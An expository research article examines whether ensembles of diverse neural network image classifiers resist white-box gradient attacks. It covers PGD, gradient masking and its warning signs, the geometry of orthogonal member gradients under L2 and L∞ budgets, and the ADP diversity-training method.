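# Do Ensembles of Diverse Neural Networks Resist White-Box Gradient Attacks?

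## White-box attacks on ensembles and the problem of masked gradients

An ensemble is a set of classifiers, here neural networks called its members, whose outputs are combined into one answer by a fixed rule. Members that make different mistakes tend to correct one another, so an ensemble usually scores a little better than its individual members. This suggests a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. If the members have enough diversity (a measured difference between them, for instance in their predictions or design), an alteration that fools one should leave the others correct, and the combined answer should still be right. It is much less obvious that this works against an attacker who can inspect every member and compute an alteration against all of them at once. It is also hard to measure whether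 it works, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence.

### The attacker and the budget

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies how much the attacker may change the input and what the attacker knows. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every value by up to ε, while an L2 budget limits the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, common budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, far more than the L2 budget allows. But an attacker with that L2 budget can change a few pixels by much more than 8/255.

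A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the rule that combines the members. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, justify this assumption with an old principle of cryptography, that one should assume the enemy knows the system. The defender may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but may not keep the design secret.

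The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after a stated attack at a stated perturbation budget. This is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack at that budget, since a better attack can lower it. A high figure may therefore reflect a good defence or a poor attack.

### How the gradient runs through an ensemble

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which training minimizes and the attacker tries to increase. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, which adds ε to each pixel value where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. They argued that such a crude method should work because neural networks behave largely linearly. For a linear function, the best L∞ perturbation of size ε shifts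 the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so even with ε fixed, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. At ε = 0.25, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the examples produced this way.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concludes that averaging models does not significantly reduce their vulnerability. This is expected if the models behave linearly, because an average of linear functions is also linear, and the attacker can still use the sign of its weights.

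A single step is a weak test, however, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats the now settled view that it underestimates the worst case. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct class, α is the step size, and Π clips every pixel value back into the allowed budget. (In L2, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and Π shortens any perturbation that exceeds the budget.) The search normally begins at a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made PGD the standard, partly because of an experiment with 100,000 random starts per image, in which the runs ended at similar loss values. This suggested that other gradient methods would find little that PGD had missed. PGD is still the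 usual benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

What L means for an ensemble depends on the combination rule, and three rules are common. Suppose there are n members, and member i gives the correct class probability pᵢ and has loss Lᵢ = −log pᵢ. If the ensemble averages probabilities, its loss is minus the logarithm of the average, and the chain rule gives

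∇L = w₁∇L₁ + … + wₙ∇Lₙ, with wᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

The attacker follows a weighted sum of the members' gradients, with larger weights on the members that still classify the input correctly. But with two classes, member i's whole contribution is proportional to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is nearly zero both for a member that the attack has already fooled and for one that predicts the right class with near certainty. The attack may therefore get the least gradient from the members it most needs to fool.

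An ensemble may instead average logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. Each of the n members has the same weight, 1/n, but a member whose logits are on a larger scale influences the average more. Both kinds of average are differentiable, but a majority vote has zero gradient almost everywhere because its output stays constant as the members' scores change and jumps only when a vote changes. The zero gradient stops only attacks that differentiate the vote itself.

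### Why low transfer answers the weaker attacker

Diversity could not protect an ensemble if every adversarial example fooled every network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gave discouraging early evidence that a relatively large fraction of examples also fool networks with different layers or initial weights, and even networks trained on separate data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that transfer was only partial on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An Inception v3 network misclassified 69.6% of the one-step adversarial examples computed on itself, 43.8% of those computed on the related Inception v4, and 22.0% of clean images. Iterated attacks are stronger than one-step attacks against the network they target, but they transfer less well.

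Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, observed that an attack that misleads one network may not mislead another, and proposed plain ensembles of ten networks as a defence on their own.

Failed transfer attacks between members do not show that an ensemble resists white-box attacks. A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one network and tries it on a second, so a failure shows only that one perturbation, chosen without regard to the second network, did not fool it. A white-box attacker needs something much easier to find, which is any perturbation within the budget that fools enough members to change the combined answer. Each member may have a vast set of perturbations that fool it. If the best perturbation for one member fails on another, that is little evidence about whether their sets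 overlap, which depends partly on the angles between the members' gradients. The attacker also doesn't always have to fool every member. If the ensemble votes, fooling a bare majority is enough, and if it averages outputs, a few members that are confidently wrong may outweigh others that are right with less confidence.

Early evidence suggested that the overlap is large. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined several weak defences and found that an attack on a set of detectors needed only slightly more distortion than an attack on the strongest detector alone. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that resists a white-box attacker also resists one who knows less, but the converse does not hold. Transfer tests are still worth running, mainly because they can reveal that a direct attack has gone wrong. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) recommends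 running one alongside a strong direct attack.

### Five ways an attack can fail

Gradient masking is a property of a defence that makes its gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. The term is easily overused. When an attack on an ensemble misses adversarial examples that exist, the cause may be the defence's gradients or how the attacker used them, and the two problems need different remedies.

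An ensemble can appear robust simply because the attack took too few steps. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested an ensemble trained for diverse predictions, whose published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% at ε = 0.01. The original attacks had taken ten steps of ε/10. These add up to ε, so a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit of its allowed change only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With 250 larger steps, accuracy fell to 10%. The original result was due to a weak attack, not masked gradients.

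Numerical saturation is gradient masking in the strict sense. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, p) carries the factor 1 − p on the correct class and the small remaining probabilities on the others. As p approaches 1, all of these shrink until the computer rounds them to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 79.7% accuracy, barely below the clean 81.3%, while other attacks at the same budget reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, was enough to make PGD effective again. An ensemble of n networks can accidentally create the same problem if it adds its members' logits instead of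 averaging them, because its decisions stay the same but its logits are n times as large and saturate sooner.

A combination rule that blocks gradients, such as a majority vote, is another form of masking. The general way around it is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker computes the defence's output exactly as the defender would, but replaces the non-differentiable step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well worked far worse or not at all. Tramèr and colleagues used a cruder method against three networks that vote. They ran PGD on the average of the networks' probabilities and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, even though they knew the average was an imperfect stand-in for the vote,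 since it can favour the wrong class when only one member does.

Randomness also masks gradients. If the defence draws random numbers for each input or picks a member at random, a gradient computed from one draw may be of little use for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws before each step, because the gradient of an expected output is the expected gradient. Croce and Hein used 20 draws per step. If an ensemble picks among a few members with known probabilities, the attacker can compute the expectation exactly as a short sum instead of sampling. Masking explains why a single-draw attack fails, but a failure with the exact expectation needs another explanation. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows ImageNet pictures on which a standard self-tuning PGD fooled neither of two networks, while an attack made for such ensembles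 fooled both within the same budget of 4/255. The standard attack failed because it used the available gradients badly.

The fifth cause, and the one most specific to ensembles, is that the members' gradients partly cancel. Strauss and colleagues observed this without quite recognising it. Their ten CIFAR-10 networks, which differed only in their random initial weights, scored 84.5% together on clean images. An iterated attack at ε = 0.02 cut this to 52.3% when it followed the gradient of a single member, but only to 68.3% when it followed the average of all ten, even though the average uses more information. They suggested that the members' gradients lead towards different maxima and interfere with each other in later steps. This is plausible, but two details of the attack probably weakened it further. It took eight steps of 0.0025, which again add up to exactly ε, so any pixel whose combined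 gradient changed sign could not reach the full perturbation. The plain average of the members' loss gradients also lacks the weights wᵢ, so it is not the gradient of the ensemble's loss. A member that is already wrong has a large loss gradient, which continues to counteract the gradients of members that are still right without helping the attack.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect inside one network, whose loss is the difference between two class scores. In its toy example, the input is the number 0, and the attack can change it by at most 2. The attack follows the steeper term to +2, where the classifier is still right, and misses the error at −2, which it would have reached by following the weaker term alone. Attacking each term separately before attacking the whole loss exposed this problem in 6 of 17 defended networks.

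Ma and colleagues count this cancellation as a new type of gradient masking. The label fits ensembles poorly, because each member's gradient is sound and only their sum is misleading. A white-box attacker can use the gradients one at a time or weight them at will. Cancellation is therefore better described as a fault of the attack, unless two members require opposite changes everywhere within the budget. In that case no perturbation fools both, and the ensemble's measured robustness is real. A small combined gradient at the starting point can occur in either case, so it is not enough to distinguish them.

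### Warning signs

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed how often masking deceives competent researchers. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that results from how a defence is built. They identified three types: shattered gradients (absent or incorrect), stochastic gradients (random), and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, each within the threat model its inventors had chosen. The other two defences both used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training.

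Certain results are impossible unless an attack has gone wrong. The clearest example is accuracy above chance at a very large perturbation budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten classes. One ensemble's published accuracy at that budget was nearly 40%. Its inventors cited the same curve as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy dropped steeply as the budget grew, but a working attack would have reduced it to 10% or lower.

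An iterated attack can do everything a one-step attack does and then continue, so the one-step attack should never beat it. The results of Strauss and colleagues look suspect because one step along the averaged gradient left 33.0% accuracy, while eight small steps left 68.3%. The single step was allowed a larger perturbation (0.03 against 0.02), which explains part of the gap but hardly all of it.

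If the results change when the attack takes more steps, that suggests the attack had not converged, and it is not evidence for or against gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255, a white-box attack usually converges within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they mention a case that needed a million.

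The strongest sign of masked gradients is a transfer attack that beats the white-box attack, because the white-box attacker could have used the transferred examples too. One of the nine defences of 2018 recoded each pixel as a row of zeros and ones. Athalye and colleagues noticed that, in its inventors' own results, accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% under examples transferred from another network.

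The fullest study of this paradox is *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Despite its name, it concerns a single network, and other networks only supply training examples. It began with an Inception v3 network that earlier researchers had trained on one-step perturbations. At ε = 16/256, this network misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples computed on itself, compared with 69.6% for the undefended version, but it misclassified 36.3% of examples computed on Inception v4. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the gradient step, the white-box error rose to 64.8%. The adversarial examples still existed, but training had curved the loss so sharply around each image that the gradient there pointed the wrong way. The gradient was larger than in the undefended network, so a flat loss was not the cause.

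The solution was to compute some of the adversarial training examples on other networks, already trained and fixed, whose gradients the new network could not affect. With three such networks as sources, the error was 43.3% on white-box one-step examples and at most 33.4% on transferred ones. The white-box error is higher than before but much more believable, because white-box attacks now cause more errors than transferred ones, as they should. The new network did become more resistant to transferred attacks, and a related network ranked first of 70 in a 2017 competition round in which attackers could not see the defences. Against iterated white-box attacks, the new network did about as badly as the old one, which had misclassified 58.3% of examples after only two steps.

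Croce and Hein built several of these checks into AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients, so it can succeed when masked gradients stop the other three. On one defended network, accuracy was 20.4% under Square Attack and 40.0% under cross-entropy PGD. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Across 49 published models without randomness, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

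A defence can pass all these checks and still be broken. According to Ma and colleagues, the usual tests for masking do not detect cancelling gradients. Carlini and colleagues warn that their own checklist, which includes trying the attack on models deliberately built to be breakable, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Above all, they recommend an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence after asking why standard attacks might fail on it. Such an attack can still miss weaknesses when the defence's own inventors design it. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques to get past all thirteen defences they examined, three of which were ensembles.

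## How much diversity can raise the cost of an attack on all members

A well-built attack finds the adversarial examples that exist within its perturbation budget, so diversity can help only by moving those examples further from the image. How far it can move them depends mainly on the angles between the members' gradients, and can be calculated with simple algebra when the members behave linearly.

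### Orthogonal gradients and an L2 budget

Suppose that K members all classify an image correctly, with the same closest rival class and the same margin m between the logits of the correct class and that rival. Suppose also that each member is linear around the image, so that a perturbation δ changes the margin of member i to m − gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ points in the direction that lowers that margin fastest. Finally, suppose that these gradients all have L2 length G and are orthogonal (at right angles) to one another. A step along one member's gradient then doesn't change any other member's margin, so the ensemble would get a perfect score in a test of transfer attacks between members.

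An attacker who wants to fool only member i moves along gᵢ. The margin falls by G per unit of distance and reaches zero at a distance of m/G.

If the ensemble averages logits, its margin is m − ḡ·δ, where ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_K)/K. The squared lengths of orthogonal vectors add up, which gives

|ḡ| = √(K·G²)/K = G/√K

The shortest perturbation that brings the averaged margin to zero therefore has length √K·m/G. It also fools every member, because along ḡ the margin of member i falls at the rate gᵢ·ḡ/|ḡ| = (G²/K)/(G/√K) = G/√K, so all K margins reach zero together.

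If the ensemble decides by majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only q = ⌊K/2⌋ + 1 members, and the same calculation gives a distance of √q·m/G. The table lists the distances as multiples of m/G.

| Members (K) | Strict majority (q) | Majority vote | Averaged logits | Averaged logits, attacked along one member's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 8 |
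| 64 | 33 | 5.74 | 8 | 64 |

The last column shows how a weak attack makes an ensemble look more robust than it is. A step along one member's gradient lowers the averaged margin by only G/K per unit of distance, so with eight members this attack overstates the true distance almost threefold. In the linear case, a step along the averaged gradient lowers that margin more than a step of the same length along any single member's gradient. Strauss and colleagues found the opposite, which is another reason to suspect their attack.

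The averaged gradient ḡ is shorter than a member's gradient by a factor of √K, which reflects a real, though limited, gain in robustness rather than gradient masking. PGD uses only the gradient's direction, and ḡ still points along the shortest route to an error. Saturation does mask the gradient, because rounding it to zero destroys its direction as well as its length.

Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, concluded that in an ensemble of two members, orthogonal gradients can at most double the perturbation an attacker needs. They got a factor of 2 instead of √2 because they multiplied the averaged gradient by a step size without first rescaling it to unit length. The step size has to double, but the averaged gradient is shorter by a factor of √2, so the perturbation grows only by a factor of √2. They thought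 even a doubling was unlikely to be an adequate defense, because the original perturbation is imperceptible.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the same result with the roles of gradients and perturbations exchanged. For one gradient, at most 1/α² mutually orthogonal unit perturbations can each achieve a fraction α of the largest possible effect. By symmetry, one unit perturbation can achieve that fraction on at most 1/α² members with mutually orthogonal gradients. With K such members, the attacker can therefore achieve 1/√K of the full effect on all of them at once.

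### The L∞ budget and its exceptions

Under an L∞ budget of ε, the best perturbation lowers a linear member's margin by ε times the L1 norm of its gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Reducing a margin of m to zero therefore takes a budget of m/‖gᵢ‖₁ for a single member with gradient gᵢ, and m/‖ḡ‖₁ for the averaged ensemble, where ḡ is the mean of the members' gradients. Even when those gradients are orthogonal, ‖ḡ‖₁ depends on how they are spread over the pixels.

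Suppose first that the gradients are dense, so that every member reacts to every pixel, and that the members' gradient values at each pixel are independent with mean zero. Averaging K such values shrinks their typical size by a factor of √K, and the sum of these sizes over all pixels shrinks by the same factor. An attack must therefore again move the image about √K times as far to fool the ensemble as to fool one member. With thousands of pixels, chance differences between members largely even out, so the same perturbation brings all of them close to an error.

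Suppose, for illustration, that an attack can fool an undefended network at ε = 1/255. To resist attacks up to 8/255, the usual limit on a standard benchmark, an ensemble of such networks with independent gradients needs 64 members if it averages logits and 126 if it votes. Doubling the perturbation needed to fool each member would help as much as quadrupling the number of members.

The perturbation budget may be much larger than an attacker needs to fool an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues searched for mutually orthogonal L∞ perturbations that each fooled an ordinary Inception v3, and found more than 50 for 30% of the images they tested. If the network is roughly linear, the budget for those images was several times larger than a single perturbation required, and a defender would need dozens of members with mutually orthogonal gradients just to use up the surplus.

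Now suppose instead that each member reads its own set of pixels and ignores the rest. The gradients are perfectly orthogonal because no two of them are nonzero at the same pixel. But at each pixel ḡ is simply one member's gradient divided by K, so

‖ḡ‖₁ = (‖g₁‖₁ + … + ‖g_K‖₁)/K

which is the L1 norm of a single member if all are equal. The ensemble falls exactly where one member falls, and diversity has gained nothing. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so what the attacker spends on one member's pixels leaves the full allowance for the others. An L2 budget is shared, and there the factor of √K survives. A member that reads few pixels may of course be harder to fool than a network that reads the whole image, but then the gain comes from the member and not from combining it with others.

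Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022), in *D4*, built a detector of AI-generated images in a similar way, but its members divide up the image's frequencies instead of its pixels. This is feasible only where the input is redundant. About 6% of the frequency components were enough for good detection, but small subsets of pixels were not. In their theory, n such members reduce the number of orthogonal adversarial directions by a factor of n for a given L2 budget ε. That number grows with ε², so an attacker needs a budget √n times as large to restore it, which matches the calculation above.

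For L∞, Hooda and colleagues derive a reduction by n², which would mean an attack needs a perturbation n times as large, but this is hard to reconcile with the direct calculation. If the L∞ budget applies to the inputs that the members divide among themselves, the attacker can use the full ε on each member's share and fool them all with the same ε needed to fool one. If it applies to pixels, each frequency spreads over the whole image, so the gradients are dense again and a gain of about √n is plausible. The experiments don't resolve this, because they tested only attackers who query the detector without seeing inside it and left white-box attacks to future work. Those attackers succeeded 28% of the time, against more than 90% for competing detectors.

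### How well real networks fit the assumptions

Networks may have orthogonal gradients without special training. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) proves that two simple two-layer networks with different random initial weights have nearly uncorrelated input gradients, because in directions where the training data do not vary, the gradient depends mainly on the initial weights. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five ImageNet networks and found that their gradient directions were orthogonal to each other.

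Other measurements are less favourable. Adam and colleagues trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found an average cosine of 0.209 between the two networks' gradients (0 means orthogonal, 1 means identical in direction). In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), the gradients of five independently trained networks were much more closely aligned than those of the paper's defence, whose average alignment was about 0.2.

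A cosine of 0.2 sounds small, but it changes the result completely. If every pair of gradients has cosine c, the averaged ensemble falls at

√( K / (1 + (K − 1)c) ) · m/G

With c = 0.209, an ensemble of 64 members gains a factor of 2.1 instead of 8, and an ensemble of any size can gain at most 1/√c, or about 2.2. In the illustration above, the ensemble would never get much beyond 2/255.

Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, prove a theorem with the same content. They define an ensemble's vulnerability as the largest change in its loss that a perturbation of given size can cause, averaged over inputs, and show that it is proportional to 1/√K for independent gradients, with a correction for correlated ones. They take this as a reason to add members, but the correction deserves at least as much attention, since it dominates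 once K is much larger than 1/c. Their proof also assumes that the input gradients have mean zero because training has converged. This doesn't follow, because convergence makes the gradient with respect to the weights vanish but constrains the gradient with respect to the input only a little.

Gradients with negative pairwise cosines could in principle resist attack better than orthogonal ones. Three gradients of equal length at 120 degrees to one another add up to zero, so no small perturbation changes the averaged margin. This can hold only locally, because if the gradients cancelled everywhere, the average would give the same output for every image. An attacker could still defeat a majority vote by fooling two of the three members, which is possible at a distance of 2m/G, compared with 1.41m/G for orthogonal gradients.

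Adam and colleagues tested the two-member case by training pairs of networks to have opposite gradients, reaching an average cosine of about −0.91. Between these pairs, 44% to 49% of adversarial examples transferred, compared with 27% to 31% between ordinary pairs and 12% to 13% between pairs trained for orthogonal gradients. Opposite gradients should have prevented nearly all transfer. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gradients were not quite opposite and that the attack may have overshot a peak in the second network's confidence and reached a region of low confidence. They deliberately used very large perturbations, so the result mostly shows that the linear approximation fails at such distances.

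Linearity is a fairly good approximation at small distances. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted PGD to random subspaces of the image space and derived how the attack's success on a linear classifier should depend on the budget and the subspace's dimension. With an L2 budget, for example, an attacker confined to a quarter of the dimensions should need twice the ε. Real image classifiers followed this rule closely in all the experiments.

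Liu and colleagues, by contrast, used perturbations that typically changed pixel values by about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly three times the usual 8. If their networks had been linear, orthogonal gradients would have ruled out transfer. Yet a single step along one network's gradient cut the other networks' accuracy to 7% to 25% on images that all five had classified correctly. *TRS* (2021) gives a theoretical reason, proving that orthogonal gradients reliably limit transfer only if the members' losses are also smooth. Because of curvature, an attack on all members can therefore succeed with a smaller perturbation than the √K estimate implies.

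### The argument from independent failures

A much more hopeful calculation treats the members as independent voters. Strauss and colleagues reasoned informally in this way in 2017, having found no attack at small ε that misled most of their classifiers. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, turn the idea into a theorem. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that perform almost as well as the best one, and the theorem concerns a majority vote among K of them, with K odd. If a perturbation fools each member with probability at most p < 1/2, and if the failures are independent, the probability that it fools the majority is at most

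(2√(p(1 − p)))^K

With p = 0.3 and 65 members, this is about 0.35%. The ensemble's failure rate falls exponentially with K, but in the geometric calculation, the distance an attacker must cover increases only modestly for the same ensemble.

Both calculations are correct, but they assume different attackers. The theorem formally allows any rule for choosing the perturbation, but its two conditions must hold under the perturbation actually used. Those conditions are plausible when the perturbation is chosen without regard to most of the members, as random noise is. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses orthogonal input gradients as a measure of statistical independence between models under tiny perturbations. For example, Gaussian noise has statistically independent effects on two linear members with orthogonal gradients.

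An attacker who follows ḡ removes this independence. In the linear case, all margins on a given image reach zero at the same distance, so the perturbation fools either every member or none. Suppose that 30% of the images have margins small enough for the attacker's budget. Each member then fails on 30% of the images, which is below the theorem's limit of 1/2, but every member fails on the same images, so the majority vote also fails on 30%, however many members there are. With a larger budget, p rises above 1/2 and the theorem no longer applies.

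Hsu and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for correlated failures, but this version does not go to zero as members are added. If p = 0.3 and the correlation between any two members' failures can be as high as 0.2, the bound approaches 51%, which is higher than a single member's 30% failure rate. The bound may be loose, but it doesn't support the claim that a large ensemble is safe.

Ensemble members are unlikely to fail independently, even when nobody attacks them jointly. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that when different models misclassify the same adversarial example, they often assign it the same wrong class. They hypothesized that networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier. Such agreement is particularly harmful to a vote, because wrong votes spread over many classes might still leave the correct class in the lead.

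Most of the experiments by Hsu and colleagues test a different defence, in which an institution switches to another model after it notices an attack on the one in use. In one test, they ran PGD at ε = 8/255 against each of ten image classifiers with a shared, fixed backbone. The attacked model's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7%. That gain is useful to an institution that can switch in time, but the test measures how well an attack on one model transfers to the others, not how hard it is to attack all ten at once.

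Hsu and colleagues tested a joint attack on up to ten decision trees, chosen to differ as much as possible. They searched exhaustively for perturbations that fool all the chosen trees at once, and the attack became less effective as the number of trees grew. Since the search used no gradients, gradient masking can't explain the result, which agrees with the geometric calculation that each added member makes the attack harder. The samples were small, with 100 data points from each of six datasets. Hsu and colleagues also treat the computational difficulty of such a search as an advantage for the defender. Neural networks lack this protection, because one backward pass through the averaged output gives the attacker a direction that works against all members.

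### Counting directions and counting images

Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, propose the gradient diversity rating. It is the share of all directions around an image in which every member becomes less confident of the correct class, averaged over a set of test images. The definition relies on the members being approximately linear. A single network, or an ensemble of identical copies, has a rating of 1/2 because half of all directions lower its confidence. If two members' gradients are at an angle of θ radians, the rating is (π − θ)/2π, which is 1/4 when the gradients are orthogonal. K independently trained networks should have a rating of about 1/2^K. A rating of zero means that no small perturbation hurts all members at once.

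The rating measures how rare the harmful directions are, which matters to an attacker who searches at random, but it doesn't measure how far an attacker must move the input. For 64 orthogonal members the rating is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, yet a white-box attacker finds a harmful direction by adding up 64 gradients, and has to move the input only eight times as far as for one member. Adam and Speciel warn against comparing ratings out of context. Three copies of an adversarially trained network have a rating of 1/2 and may well be more robust than three different ordinary networks with a rating of 1/8. A set of classifiers that each always output one fixed class is useless, but has a perfect rating of zero.

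To test the measure, the researchers trained five ensembles of three networks on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and formed more by swapping members. Some of the training pushed the members' gradients apart. They then ran three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 images, and PGD and a variant with momentum on only 500 each. Ensembles with lower ratings tended to resist better. But PGD was very effective against both single networks and ensembles, and at larger budgets it succeeded so often that the training made little difference. The scoring also favoured the ensembles, since it counted an attack as successful only if all three members gave the same wrong answer, although two would be enough to change the outcome of a vote.

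To measure the effect of ensemble size, Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights and averaged the logits of subsets of them. He then looked for a single perturbation that, when added to each of 128 images, would push each image into its own chosen class. After 500 steps of optimization through the whole ensemble, fewer images reached their target class when the ensemble was larger. This is a white-box attack on all members, and the trend fits the calculation. However, the attack had a fixed number of steps and no fixed perturbation budget, so the result is not a robust accuracy and can't confirm the factor of √K. Part of the decline may occur because larger ensembles need more steps.

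Another of Fort's experiments suggests that an attacker with a large perturbation budget can satisfy many conditions at once. A single perturbation made one ImageNet network assign every image in batches of up to about 160 to its own target class. Each image places a separate condition on the perturbation, much as each member does when an attacker wants to fool an entire ensemble, and Fort's largest ensemble had only ten members.

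## Diverse predictions: the ADP ensemble

For nearly linear members, the size of the perturbation an attack needs depends on the angles between the members' input gradients. Members can also differ in what they predict. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) encouraged this difference with a training method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). ADP trains all members to favour the correct class but to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. An adversarial example must push the ensemble towards some wrong class, so Pang and colleagues expected an example that makes one member predict "cat" to have little effect on a member that gives "cat" a very low probability.

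### The training objective

Let K members each output a vector of probabilities over L classes, Fᵏ for member k, and let the ensemble output their average F. For an image whose correct class is y, ADP trains all members together to minimize

−log F¹(y) − … − log Fᴷ(y) − α·H(F) − β·log V²

The first K terms are the members' ordinary cross-entropy losses. H(F) is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, which grows as the probability spreads evenly over the classes. Deleting the correct class from each member's prediction and rescaling the remaining L − 1 numbers to unit length gives K vectors, and V² is the squared volume they span. For two members this is the squared area of a parallelogram, 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the vectors. V² is 1 if all the vectors are orthogonal and 0 if any two coincide. Since probabilities can't be negative, the vectors are orthogonal only when no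 two members give probability to the same wrong class.

Suppose three members see a picture of a dog, and the only other classes are cat, frog and ship. Each member gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and divides the remaining 0.3 among cat, frog and ship, in that order.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | V² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 0.648 |
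| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 |

In the middle row, every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.4. Any two of these members give V² = 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and all three give V² = 1 − 3(0.4)² + 2(0.4)³ = 0.648. The average prediction in every row is 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for each wrong class, so the cross-entropy and entropy are also the same, and only the volume term differs between rows. The logarithm in that term makes the loss infinite for the first row.

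The volume term can't work alone. Because it rescales the wrong-class probabilities, their size doesn't matter, and Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term the best solution is still for every member to give the correct class a probability of 1. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. If the networks could produce any output at all, the probability p of the correct class would satisfy

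1/p = (α/K) · log( p(L − 1)/(1 − p) )

With three members, ten classes and α = 2, the main setting in the experiments, p is about 0.59, so the ensemble's predictions are uncertain by design. Each member would give a probability of about 0.14 to each of three wrong classes, to which the other two members would give zero.

### Diverse outputs with identical gradients

The volume term depends on the predictions at the training images, not on how they change nearby. Suppose that near one image, member k has logits aₖ + Wₖδ, where δ is the perturbation, aₖ a fixed vector and Wₖ a matrix. At the image itself δ is zero, so V² depends only on the vectors aₖ, while the gradient of any difference between two logits, such as dog minus cat, depends only on Wₖ.

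Two members with different vectors and the same matrix can therefore have a V² close to 1 and identical gradients, so the perturbation that best lowers "dog" relative to "cat" in one has the same effect in the other. Two members with the same vector and suitably different matrices have a V² of 0, yet their gradients can be orthogonal. ADP's objective does not require different gradients, but it may still separate them indirectly, since it shapes the outputs on thousands of images. Pang and colleagues plotted the members' last hidden features and found them much more different than in an ordinary ensemble.

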